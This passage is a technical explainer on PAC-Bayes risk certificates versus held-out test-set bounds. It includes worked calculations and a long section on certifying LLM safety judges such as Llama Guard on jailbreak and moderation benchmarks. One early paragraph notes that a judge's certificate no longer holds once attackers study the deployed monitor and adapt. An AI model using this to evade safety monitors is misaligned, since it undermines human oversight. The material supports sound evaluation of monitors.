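The theorem assumes that the certification examples are independent. Suppose a company labels 3,000 chatbot replies from 300 conversations with ten replies each, and its judge tends to get a whole conversation right or wrong. With an empirical risk of 0.05 and a divergence of 5 nats, 3,000 independent examples would give a certificate of 0.073. If the judge is either right on all ten replies in a conversation or wrong on all ten, there are only 300 independent examples, which give a certificate of 0.134.

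Treating each conversation as one example, with its average error as the loss, fixes this problem. The average lies between 0 and 1, so the PAC-Bayes-kl bound applies with *n* = 300. A reader can detect the problem by asking how the examples were collected and whether several came from the same person, document or day. Removing duplicates also matters, because copying every example once doubles *n* without adding information.

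The certificate also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the certification set. For a judge that monitors a language model, Lamb and colleagues point out that this distribution includes the monitored model, its system prompt, its decoding settings and the prompts users send. Changing any of these requires a new certificate. If the judge is unchanged, this takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. The pass needs little compute, though labelling the sample may be expensive.

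The inputs may include deliberate attacks, and one of Lamb and colleagues' benchmarks consists of jailbreak attempts. A certificate covers only attacks from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not hold if attackers study the deployed judge and change their methods.

Both problems also affect held-out test sets, because test-set bounds assume independent examples from an unchanging distribution too. Ten replies from one conversation are just as dependent in a test set, and a test set drawn from last year's users measures performance on those users, not on current ones.

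A certificate still gives a weaker bound when the input distribution changes by a known amount. If at most 10% of new inputs come from an unknown source and the rest from the certified distribution, the worst case is an error on every unknown input, so a certificate of 0.049 becomes 0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1, or about 0.144. The same reasoning applies to a certificate for a mixture. The jailbreak benchmark combines responses from ten language models, and Lamb and colleagues warn that a certificate for the mixture does not transfer to any one of them. If each model supplied a tenth of the responses, a mixture certificate of 0.05 would guarantee only that the judge's error rate on any single model's responses is at most 0.5.

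## Comparing the certificate with a held-out test set

A PAC-Bayes certificate can avoid all of those mistakes and still be the wrong choice, because a held-out test set may give a smaller upper bound on the error rate. Whether it does depends mostly on the number of labelled examples, and partly on how the test errors are converted into a bound.

### Test errors, test-set bounds and certificates

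The test error, the test-set bound and the PAC-Bayes certificate are easy to confuse. The test error is the share of held-out examples that the predictor gets wrong. It estimates the risk without a confidence level, and the true risk may well be higher. The test-set bound is an upper limit on the risk, computed from the held-out errors, that holds with a stated confidence. If a predictor gets 3 of 100 held-out examples wrong, its test error is 3% and its test-set bound is 7.6% at 95% confidence. A PAC-Bayes certificate is also an upper limit with a stated confidence, but it is computed from examples that helped to train the predictor.

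The fair comparison for a certificate is a test-set bound at the same confidence level. Comparing it with the test error alone shows how much slack the certificate has, but not what guarantee the held-out examples would have given, because the test error makes no allowance for sampling variation.

Many people compute an upper limit on the true error by treating the test error as roughly normal and adding two standard deviations. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, shows that this can fail badly at low error rates. If a predictor makes no errors on 100 examples, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the rule gives an upper limit of zero, whereas the correct 95% limit is 3.0%.

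### Two formulas for held-out examples

Suppose a predictor makes *k* errors on *m* held-out examples that played no part in choosing it. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *m* tosses of a biased coin. The binomial-tail bound is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still have probability δ:

$$L(h)\;\le\;\max\left\{p:\;\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{m-i}\ge\delta\right\}$$

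The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the maximum can be found by bisection. Langford calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for any predictor whose risk is not too small, it fails on almost exactly a fraction δ of samples. If the predictor makes no errors on the test set, the bound equals 1 − δ^(1/*m*), which is about 3/*m* at 95% confidence.

The Chernoff bound is looser but has a neater form. To derive it, apply Markov's inequality to an exponential of the error count. For any positive λ, the probability of *k* or fewer errors is at most

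$$e^{\lambda k}\left(p\,e^{-\lambda}+1-p\right)^{m}$$

and the best choice of λ turns this into exp(−*m* kl(*k*/*m*‖*p*)). Setting that equal to δ gives

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(h)\,\|\,L(h)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

where the empirical risk comes from the held-out examples. The Chernoff bound also works for any loss between 0 and 1, whereas the binomial tail needs every answer to be either right or wrong. It is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without the divergence and without the ln(2√*n*) term.

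Langford describes both kinds of guarantee as a game between a learner and a verifier. For a test-set bound, the learner hands over a finished predictor and the verifier then draws fresh examples. For a PAC-Bayes bound, the learner must commit to a prior before seeing the data. An outside auditor can therefore compute a test-set bound without knowing how the predictor was trained, but can trust a PAC-Bayes bound only with evidence that the learner chose the prior before seeing the data.

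### The 4.9% certificate against held-out images

The earlier worked example had 30,000 certification images, an error rate of 2.0% on them, a divergence of 300 nats, and a certificate of 4.9% at 96.5% confidence. Suppose the analyst had instead held out 3,000 of those images, and the predictor trained on the rest misclassified 60 of the held-out images. The table gives the test-set bounds at the same confidence for this sample and for two smaller ones with the same error rate.

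| Held-out sample | Binomial tail | Chernoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60 errors in 3,000 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 6 errors in 300 | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 4 errors in 200 | 4.8% | 5.7% |

Matching the certificate computed from 30,000 images takes 294 held-out images with the Chernoff formula and 200 with the binomial tail. At 95% confidence the Chernoff figure would be 263, so matching the confidence levels matters a little even here.

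The comparison assumes that the held-out predictor also misclassifies 2% of images, although it has slightly fewer to learn from. At that rate it would get 60 of the 3,000 test images wrong, and it could get about 125 wrong before its binomial limit reached 4.9%. Losing a tenth of the certification images is unlikely to double its error rate. With a dataset this large, the held-out test does much better than the certificate.

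With 60 examples in total, the decision is much harder because each example held out for testing is a serious loss to training. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on the held-out examples as well would have cut the true error from 0.5 to 0.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Both methods should start with the same total number of labelled examples. A study that computes a certificate from the whole training set and a test-set bound from a separate official test set gives the second method extra labels. (For Dziugaite and Roy's digit networks, where the certificates were 16% to 22% and held-out data gave around 3%, the difference is too large for this to matter.)

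Both methods should also have the same total failure probability, which is δ + δ′ for a certificate. If either method uses the best of several splits, its limit should include a union-bound correction for that choice.

Each predictor should be trained only on the data its method leaves available for training, and each guarantee should be applied only to the predictor it was computed for. People often compute a test error, then retrain on all the data and deploy the result. The retrained predictor is usually better, but the test-set bound does not apply to it, so a fair comparison has to use the predictor from before the retraining.

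Finally, the comparison should report the actual risk of both predictors as well as the two guarantees, since the method with the lower guarantee may produce the worse predictor. Measuring the actual risk requires a large extra sample that neither method has used. Researchers can get one from benchmark or synthetic data, but someone with only 60 labels can't.

If a predictor is finished before the labels arrive, there is no need to split the data. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) start from a trained control policy for simulated walking and running tasks and collect fresh episodes from it. They fit networks to the returns (the total reward in each episode) and certify those networks with the recursive PAC-Bayes method. The networks need this kind of certificate because they learn from the episodes. For the policy's average return,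 though, independent fresh episodes are already a test set. If the returns have known limits, they can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the Chernoff bound then gives a guarantee without a prior or a divergence term.

### What the comparison looked like in 2005

Langford compared the two approaches on support vector machines, using eight datasets of 145 to 1,428 examples. He held out 30% of each dataset for a test-set bound, and computed a PAC-Bayes bound first from the other 70% and then from all the data, with a failure probability of 0.01.

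The PAC-Bayes bound used a standard Gaussian prior over the weights and a posterior shifted by a distance μ towards the trained classifier, which makes the divergence μ²/2. A larger μ makes the randomised classifier agree more often with the trained one, but it also increases the divergence penalty. Suppose all 145 examples lie on the correct side of the boundary with a normalised margin of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. With μ = 7, the randomised classifier errs on 8% of them, although the trained classifier errs on none. The divergence is 24.5 nats, and the bound on the randomised classifier's error rate is about 38%. No other value of μ gives a usefully lower bound.

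Using all the data improved the PAC-Bayes bounds somewhat, but not enough to match the test-set bounds. The PAC-Bayes bounds were still informative, which was unusual at the time for bounds computed from training data. Langford advised reporting test-set bounds as standard practice. He also noted that one can combine the two kinds of bound, and that training-set bounds might do better with smaller samples.

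Langford had some evidence for that last point from the Occam's Razor bound, which applies to a list of candidates with prior weights *P*(*h*) and is the binomial-tail bound with δ replaced by δ*P*(*h*). On several decision-tree problems, he computed this bound from all the data and compared it with a test-set bound from a 20% holdout. The Occam bound was sometimes better on the smaller datasets.

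Anyone choosing from a short list should still consider the Occam bound first. For Li and Long's five-vote maths predictor, which had a prior weight of 1/4 and made about 26 errors on 659 problems, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound was 0.078, while the Occam bound is about 0.060 at the same confidence. The Chernoff version of the Occam bound gives about 0.065, as does minimising Catoni's bound over β without correcting for the choice of β. There is no general proof that a bound minimised this way is valid, but the union bound proves it when the posterior puts all its weight on one listed candidate.

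### How low PAC-Bayes bounds of the usual form can go

If the posterior equals the prior, nothing has been learned from the certification set, so that set is a test set for the prior. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is looser than a test-set bound in this case, though it ought to be as tight, because it still has the extra term ln(2√*n*)/*n*. The difference is severe for small samples and becomes small as *n* grows. For a predictor with 2 errors on 30 examples, at 90% confidence, the binomial tail gives an upper limit of 0.168 on the error rate, the Chernoff bound gives 0.207, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with *Q* = *P* gives 0.289. With 60 errors on 3,000 examples, at 96.5% confidence, the three limits are 0.025, 0.027 and 0.032.

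Foong and colleagues asked how much of this anyone could recover. They worked with a general theorem in which any suitable convex function Δ can measure the gap between empirical risk and risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all *Q*,

$$\Delta\big(\hat L(Q),L(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\!\big(I_\Delta(n)/\delta\big)}{n}$$

Here *I*_Δ(*n*) is the average of exp(*n*Δ) over samples, for a predictor whose risk is fixed at the value that makes this average largest. Setting Δ to the small kl gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, for which *I*_Δ(*n*) is at most 2√*n*. Catoni's bound uses a different Δ, for which *I*_Δ(*n*) = 1. Most standard PAC-Bayes bounds are special cases of this theorem or looser versions of those cases.

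They proved that no choice of Δ gives a lower limit than

$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat L(Q),\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

which is the PAC-Bayes-kl limit without its ln(2√*n*) term. The reason is a kind of conservation. A function Δ could tighten the bound by rising above the small kl, since a larger left-hand side rules out more values of the risk. But Foong and colleagues show that if Δ exceeds the small kl by as much as *A* anywhere, then ln *I*_Δ(*n*)/*n* is at least *A*, so the right-hand side rises by at least as much. Because this is true for each dataset, it is also true on average over datasets, for any prior and any learning algorithm.

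When *Q* = *P*, this best conceivable limit is exactly the Chernoff bound. The binomial tail is strictly lower, so no PAC-Bayes bound of this form can reduce to it. In the example with 30 observations, a perfect choice of Δ could lower the bound from 0.289 to 0.207 at best, still above the 0.168 given by the binomial tail.

Anyone who has computed a valid bound of this form can also compute the expression above. If the two values are close, there is little point in looking for a better Δ. The expression has not been proven to be a valid bound, so it cannot serve as a certificate.

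### Thirty and sixty points on a line

Foong and colleagues built artificial tasks to compare the methods when each is at its best. Each input is a single number, and its label depends on whether a smooth random curve is above or below a threshold at that point. Each task has 30 or 60 labelled points.

They trained a separate neural network for each bound, on 80,000 such tasks, to turn a dataset into a predictor while making that bound as low as possible on average. These networks took the place of a standard learning algorithm. For the PAC-Bayes bounds, the network also learned to produce a prior from the first part of the data, and in one version it learned Δ too. They then measured the bounds, at 90% confidence, and the actual risks on 1,024 new tasks, varying the share of the data given to the prior (or to training, for the test-set bounds) from zero to 80%.

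The PAC-Bayes-kl bound did worst, understandably, since it was the only PAC-Bayes bound with nothing to tune. With 40% of the data used for the prior, Catoni's bound and the bound with a learned Δ were slightly lower than the best Chernoff test-set bound at any split. The binomial tail bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, was the lowest of all. Catoni's bound and the learned-Δ bound nearly matched the expression that no Δ can beat, so better tuning of Δ would not have changed the ranking.

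One of the 30-point tasks shows what the user is choosing between. The test-set method trained on 12 points and tested on 18.

| Method | Upper limit on risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, binomial tail | 0.20 | 0.087 |
| Test set, Chernoff | 0.24 | 0.087 |
| PAC-Bayes, learned Δ | 0.22 | 0.045 |

The PAC-Bayes predictor learned from all 30 points and made about half as many errors. This gap was typical, as the test-set method's predictors had roughly twice the average risk of the PAC-Bayes ones at the 40% split. The held-out test is the better choice here for someone who must guarantee the lowest limit to a regulator, but PAC-Bayes is better for someone who wants fewer errors and can accept a limit of 0.22 instead of 0.20.

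It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary problems. A practitioner with 30 labels rarely has 80,000 similar tasks from which to learn a prior, and the PAC-Bayes results depend on a good prior. The test-set method also benefited from those tasks, so it is hard to tell which method's results would worsen more without them. Foong and colleagues also compared data splits without correcting for the choice among them, which is reasonable for ranking methods, but a real certificate would need that correction.

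### Two open problems since then

Foong and colleagues ended by asking whether some Δ can always attain the limit without the ln(2√*n*) term, and whether any PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the binomial tail when the posterior equals the prior. Later work has made some progress on both questions but has settled neither.

Hellström and Guedj (2023) proved in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* that the small-kl bound holds without its logarithmic term when the empirical risk, the risk and the divergence are averaged over all the samples that might have been drawn. They also extended the analysis to losses with no upper limit, where other functions replace the small kl. A certificate, however, has to hold with a stated probability for the one sample that the analyst has, and they emphasise that the bound without the logarithmic term is still unproven for that purpose.

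Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, derived a bound without the term in a new way, from the fact that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Their result covers single predictors from a finite list. With a uniform prior, its tightest form is the Chernoff version of the Occam bound, which a union bound already gives. With a non-uniform prior, it is looser than the Occam bound because it uses the smallest prior probability for every predictor. It doesn't cover the hard case of a posterior that spreads its weight over many predictors, as every Gaussian posterior does.

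*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) derives its bound from a gambler's winnings in a betting game instead of from the general theorem. The bound is provably tighter than Maurer's version of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, and it holds at every sample size simultaneously. The improvement was clear in some of the paper's simulations, but in others a closely related version gave nearly the same values as Maurer's.

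The closest attempt at solving the second problem combines the two kinds of bound. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) picks a reference predictor using part of the data and applies the binomial tail to its errors on the rest. A PAC-Bayes bound then covers only the difference in loss between the posterior and the reference predictor. If the two are identical, the difference is zero on every example, but the PAC-Bayes bound stays above zero because it includes a logarithmic term of about ln(4√*n*/δ)/*n*. At 90% confidence this adds about a quarter of a percentage point with 3,000 examples, and about 16 points with 30.

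### Shrinking four real datasets

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in the same year as Foong and colleagues. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, they took four public datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples and randomly deleted a growing share of each, up to 98%. At each size, they trained an ordinary network on 90% of the remaining data and computed test-set bounds from the other 10%. They also trained a randomised network on all the remaining data and computed a PAC-Bayes certificate, using a prior learned from part of that data. The total failure probability was 0.035 for both methods.

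Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the certificates and the test-set bounds were close on the full datasets. Once they had deleted 75% or more of the data, the certificates were clearly lower than both the Chernoff and the binomial-tail test-set bounds. The difference was largest for Spambase and Bioresponse, which were reduced to 92 and 75 examples. Their test-set bounds were between 0.7 and 0.8, while the certificates stayed below 0.2 for Spambase and 0.5 for Bioresponse. The difference was smaller for HAR and Mammography, which still had more than 200 examples each after the largest deletion. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues concluded that self-certified learning had been achieved for small datasets.

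The size of the test set explains much of this. A tenth of 92 examples is nine, and a classifier that got all nine right would still have a binomial limit of 0.31. The PAC-Bayes method could use up to half of the examples for its certificate. If the test-set method had also held out half and made 5 errors on those 46 examples, its limit would have been about 0.23. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say that holding out 20% gave similar results, but 20% of 92 is only 18. Foong and colleagues had tried a range of splits and found that the binomial tail did best with 60% held out. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different datasets and training methods, but the choice of split seems at least as important.

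The Spambase certificate is also surprisingly low. With 46 certification examples and no divergence, 2 errors give a certificate of 0.23, so a certificate below 0.2 requires an error rate of around 2%. However, the same group's networks misclassified 6.5% of Spambase test messages after learning a prior from 40 times as many examples. Training the posterior on the certification examples could lower its error on them, but moving away from the prior adds to the divergence. The certificate may be this low because the calculation divided by all 92 examples, as the group's CIFAR-10 calculations appear to have done. At an error rate of 6.5%, dividing by 92 gives 0.20 and dividing by 46 gives 0.27.

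A certificate of 0.27 would still be far better than a limit of 0.7 from nine test examples. So the study shows that a very small test set gives a poor guarantee, but not that PAC-Bayes beats a test set of sensible size.

### Testing the prior instead

For the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, testing the learned prior on the certification set gave a smaller upper limit on the error rate than the PAC-Bayes certificate did. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* for 14 certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published in two earlier papers. They treated each prior's published test error as its error rate on the certification set and computed a Chernoff bound at the same 96.5% confidence. The table shows six of the 14, with half the data used for the prior.

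| Dataset | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound for the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Bioresponse | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| HAR | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| Electricity | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 0.195 | 0.174 |

The test-set bound was lower in 13 of the 14 cases. Using the binomial tail would have lowered it slightly more, and the published MNIST and CIFAR-10 certificates are probably too low, so the comparison if anything favours PAC-Bayes. Picard-Weibel and colleagues assume 30,000 certification images for CIFAR-10 where there were 25,000, but correcting this only raises the bound from 0.174 to 0.175. They describe the PAC-Bayes step in such experiments as "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

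Electricity is the exception, where the certificate is better than the held-out bound. With 18,124 certification examples, a certificate of 0.223 is possible only if the posterior's error on them was about 0.21 or less. The prior's test error was 0.221, so the posterior must have learned something useful from the second half of the data, with a divergence low enough to keep the certificate below the held-out bound.

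The same condition applies to the worked example with the 4.9% certificate. If the prior erred on 4.5% of the 30,000 certification images, a Chernoff bound would limit its risk to 4.8%. The posterior, with an error of 2.0% and a divergence of 300 nats, would then have a slightly worse guarantee than the prior, although it is probably a much better predictor. Its guarantee would be better only if the second stage of training removed well over half of the prior's errors without increasing the divergence.

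Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example in which a PAC-Bayes guarantee is far better than any test of the prior. The prior gives equal weight to two predictors, one that makes no errors and one that is wrong half the time, so its average error is 0.25. With 500 examples, a simple PAC-Bayes bound for the posterior gives 0.062 at 95% confidence. But nobody would deploy the prior, so a better comparison is with a held-out test of the predictor one would choose. Using 250 examples to pick the better predictor and the other 250 to test it gives an upper bound of 0.012 on its error. On all 500 examples, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives 0.015 and the Occam bound gives 0.007. Reusing the data therefore beats the held-out test here with the Occam bound, but not with either PAC-Bayes bound.

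They also prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest value any posterior can reach depends only on how the prior spreads its weight over different levels of empirical risk. A low certificate therefore requires a prior that already favours accurate predictors, as it did for the Gibbs posterior. Small datasets have few examples from which to learn such a prior, and they are also where holding out a test set hurts most.

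A certificate therefore has a good chance of beating a well-chosen test set only in a fairly narrow range of cases. Labels have to be scarce enough that holding some out damages training, and a good prior has to come from a source other than those labels. For neural networks in general, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still puts the train/test split well ahead. Large pretrained models are a more promising case because they come with a strong prior, and comparisons for language-model judges began to appear in 2026.

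## Certifying adapted large models from few labelled examples

A large pretrained model can often do much of a task without any labelled examples, so a small adaptation may be enough. Recent certificates use the size of this adaptation in bits. The prior gives more weight to adaptations with shorter descriptions, and the posterior puts all its weight on one compressed adaptation. The KL divergence is then that adaptation's description length in bits, times ln 2.

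### Bits in place of distances

Suppose an analyst fixes a code in advance that gives every possible adaptation its own string of zeros and ones, with no string forming the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality, a standard result about codes, guarantees that the values 2^(−*B*), where *B* is the length of each string, add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as prior probabilities. If the posterior puts all its weight on an adaptation *h* with a string of *B* bits, then

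$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}\le B\ln 2$$

A 100-bit adaptation therefore adds 69 nats to the bound's complexity term, whether the pretrained model has a million weights or eight billion. The pretrained weights add nothing to this term, provided that the certification examples were not used to choose them. The certificate also applies to the single deployed model, so it requires no weight sampling.

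The analyst fine-tunes the model as usual on all the labelled examples, compresses the result in several ways, computes a certificate for each compressed version and keeps the version with the lowest. This selection replaces gradient descent on the bound.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) introduced the approach by compressing ImageNet classifiers, but its bounds were far from tight. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) compressed networks much further by training only a few thousand directions in weight space. A CIFAR-10 network then took 1.2 kilobytes to describe and had an error bound of 58.2%. For a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, the changes made by fine-tuning took 1.0 kilobyte, and the bound fell to 35.1%.

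Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extended the method to language models, treating whole documents as the independent examples. Their best certificate for a small GPT-2 model bounded its next-token error at 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. Compression also made predictions much worse, with the certified model averaging 10.53 bits per token on new text, compared with 4.35 for the original. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) computed bounds over tokens instead of documents, which required less compression, and its certified models wrote noticeably more coherent text.

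### From 576 bits to 80

Lamb and colleagues apply the idea to five safety judges from two families, Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3Guard (0.6, 4 and 8 billion). Each judge was already trained for safety classification and only has to adapt to a benchmark's definition of unsafe content.

The usual way to adapt such a model with little compute is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Even LoRA adaptors are too large to certify. On BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, the compressed adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, or at least 1.8 nats for each of the 300,567 examples, and every LoRA certificate was vacuous.

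A much smaller variant, TinyLoRA, learns only a few numbers and multiplies them by fixed random matrices. In its smallest form, all the weight matrices in a layer share one learned number. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard has 32 layers, so its adaptation consists of 32 numbers. If each is rounded to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale factor, it can be stored in 2 bits, or 64 bits for all 32. A separate 16-bit scale for every layer adds 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues instead use one scale for all the layers, which reduces the total to 80 bits. They call this version LoRA-GT.

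Such coarse rounding can make the judge less accurate. If the scale is just large enough to avoid clipping any number, rounding turns every number below a third of the largest into zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore also try smaller scales, which clip a few large numbers but preserve more of the small ones. At 2 bits, this reduced the average rise in training error caused by rounding from 12.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

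### One certificate from its bits

Lamb and colleagues report a certificate of 0.382 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on Egida, a benchmark of jailbreak attempts, using 792 certification examples. The description of the judge must include everything learned from the data that a decoder needs to rebuild it. The table assumes a seed of 42 because the seed's length in the description depends on its value.

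| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| 32 learned numbers | 64 |
| Shared scale | 16 |
| Whether the file is compressed | 1 |
| Random seed | 10 |
| Choice among 22 configurations | 5 |
| Length of the description | 11 |
| Total | 107 |

The divergence is at most 107 × 0.693 = 74.2 nats. With the version of the bound that Lamb and colleagues use, the budget is

$$\frac{74.2+\ln\!\big((2+\sqrt{2\times 792})/0.05\big)}{792}=\frac{74.2+6.7}{792}=0.102$$

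nats per example. Their tables do not give training errors, but a training error of about 0.175 reproduces the published figure, because the kl inverse of 0.175 with this budget is 0.382. The judge's test error was 0.143, measured on only 196 examples.

Without the 107-bit description, the certificate would be 0.228, so the description adds about 15 percentage points. Each extra bit adds about a tenth of a percentage point. Keeping a separate scale for each layer would have raised the certificate to about 0.68 if the training error had stayed the same.

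The posterior is a single judge from a list with fixed prior weights, so the Occam bound applies. Its binomial-tail form would have given a slightly lower limit, about 0.373, with no trade-off.

### The charge for choosing a configuration

The 5 bits for the configuration are needed because the theorem covers every posterior only for a given prior, and each configuration amounts to a different code and therefore a different prior. The decoder cannot interpret a string of bits without knowing how many numbers it contains and how many bits each one takes. Recording which of *K* configurations produced the string takes log₂ *K* bits, rounded up, which is the union bound's ln *K* nats in other units. Choosing among a thousand configurations would take 10 bits and loosen the bound on Egida by about one percentage point.

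Choosing the learning rate still adds nothing to the model's code length, because the decoder does not need it, although *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* counts it anyway. The decoder does need the random seed, which generates the fixed matrices in TinyLoRA, so an analyst who tries many seeds has to include the choice in the code length.

The best configuration depends on the number of examples. In the worked example, moving from 2 to 4 bits per number adds about 64 bits to the judge. At the same training error, this raises the certificate by 6 points with 792 examples but only about 0.2 points with 300,567. Lamb and colleagues accordingly found that 2 bits gave the lowest average certificates on the two small benchmarks and 4 bits on the two large ones.

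### Results on four benchmarks

The table gives the range across the five judges, at 95% confidence. The last column shows ordinary LoRA in the configuration with the lowest test error.

| Benchmark | Examples | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 |
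| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 |

On BeaverTails the certificates are within two percentage points of the test error, which is tight for a bound computed from training data. On Egida they are roughly twice the test error or more, though still well below the 50% error of a coin toss. The size of the judge matters little. On BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard has a certificate of 0.174 with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.169 with 8 billion.

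Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from such small adaptors as generally slight. That is fair for several judges on BeaverTails, but on Egida three of the five judges make nearly twice as many errors with LoRA-GT as with LoRA. (Picking LoRA's configuration by its test error flatters it a little.)

The tables also omit the unadapted judge, which would be a useful comparison. All 792 examples can serve as a test set for that judge. If the unadapted Llama Guard erred on 34% of them, an ordinary Chernoff bound would give it the same certificate of 0.382. The adaptation has therefore improved the guarantee only if the original judge's error rate was above 34%.

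### The comparison with held-out data

Lamb and colleagues held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data, computed a Chernoff test-set bound on it, and compared that bound with a PAC-Bayes certificate computed from all the training data. When they held out very little, the certificate was tighter by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test-set bound became the tighter of the two once they held out about 10% of the data on those two benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other.

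PAC-Bayes has its largest advantages over test sets too small for anyone to use. For example, 0.1% of Egida is less than one example. The crossover points are more informative. A test set gives a better guarantee than PAC-Bayes once it has more than about 80 held-out examples on Egida, 130 on OpenAI Moderation and 290 on Aegis.

On Egida, the LoRA-GT version of the smaller Llama Guard has a certificate of 0.395 and a test error of 0.204. At that error rate, a held-out tenth of the data would contain 16 errors in 79 examples, which would lower the upper limit to 0.33 with the Chernoff bound or 0.29 with the binomial tail. Because a test-set bound does not depend on the model's description length, the analyst could also use ordinary LoRA, which had a test error of 0.112. Nine errors in 79 examples would give limits of 0.22 and 0.19 respectively. Training on 10% less data might raise the error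 rate a little, but probably not enough to close the gap with the certificate.

Lamb and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing among nine LoRA-GT versions of this judge. The first picks the version with the lowest certificate, and the second trains each version on 90% of the data and picks the one with the lowest error on the remaining 10%. All certificates in the table are PAC-Bayes certificates computed from the full training set.

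| Benchmark | Test error, chosen by certificate | Certificate | Test error, chosen by validation | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.204 | 0.394 | 0.168 | 0.568 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.170 | 0.366 |
| Aegis | 0.287 | 0.316 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| BeaverTails | 0.213 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.227 |

The average test errors are similar, at 0.217 and 0.209, and choosing by certificate naturally gives lower certificates. On Egida, choosing by validation gave an adaptor with four numbers per layer at 4 bits each. It made 7 fewer errors on the 196 test examples than the adaptor chosen by certificate, but its description was much longer.

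Someone who chose the judge by validation could use the 79 held-out examples to compute a test-set bound, with a union-bound correction for the nine candidates, and would report that instead of 0.568. If the chosen judge got 13 of the 79 wrong, close to its test error rate, the Chernoff limit would be about 0.32. So validation would probably have given both the better judge and the lower guarantee.

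### Does the complexity term explain generalisation?

Lamb and colleagues give another reason to prefer PAC-Bayes certificates, which is that they distinguish between adaptors of different description lengths. A test-set bound depends only on the number of held-out examples and the errors on them, so a thousand-bit adaptor and a million-bit adaptor that make the same number of errors get the same bound. In 39 of 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and loss, ranking the adaptor families by description length gave the same order as ranking them by certificate.

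This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because description length is one of the terms in the certificate. Showing that short adaptors generalise better would require comparing description length with an independent measurement, such as the gap between training and test error. The test errors alone suggest the opposite, since LoRA has the longest descriptions but a lower test error than LoRA-GT for all five judges on all four benchmarks.

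Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, make a related criticism of the 2022 compression bounds for image classifiers. When they recomputed the bounds with increasing amounts of training data, the divergence stayed almost flat on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error. They conclude that the bounds are tight mainly because this training error is high, and that they arguably measure the quality of the compression more than they explain why the original network generalises. LoRA-GT is an extreme case of the flat divergence, since with one 2-bit number per layer the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard needs 80 bits for its numbers and scale, however hard the benchmark is.

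The explanation is still partly right. A 107-bit description can pick out at most 2^107 judges, while 792 examples can be labelled safe or unsafe in 2^792 ways, so for almost every random labelling, none of those judges fits well. If one does fit the labels, they must contain a pattern that extends to new examples. A short description of a judge that fits the labels is therefore enough for good generalisation, but LoRA's test errors show that it isn't necessary.

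### Merging models with a few coefficients

Another way to keep the divergence small is to combine existing models. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* studies methods that form a weighted sum of the weights of several fine-tuned models:

$$\theta=\alpha_1\theta_1+\alpha_2\theta_2+\dots+\alpha_k\theta_k$$

The new task's examples determine only the coefficients. Two of the methods learn a single coefficient, a third learns one for each of seven models, and a fourth learns 196, one for each of 28 layers in each model.

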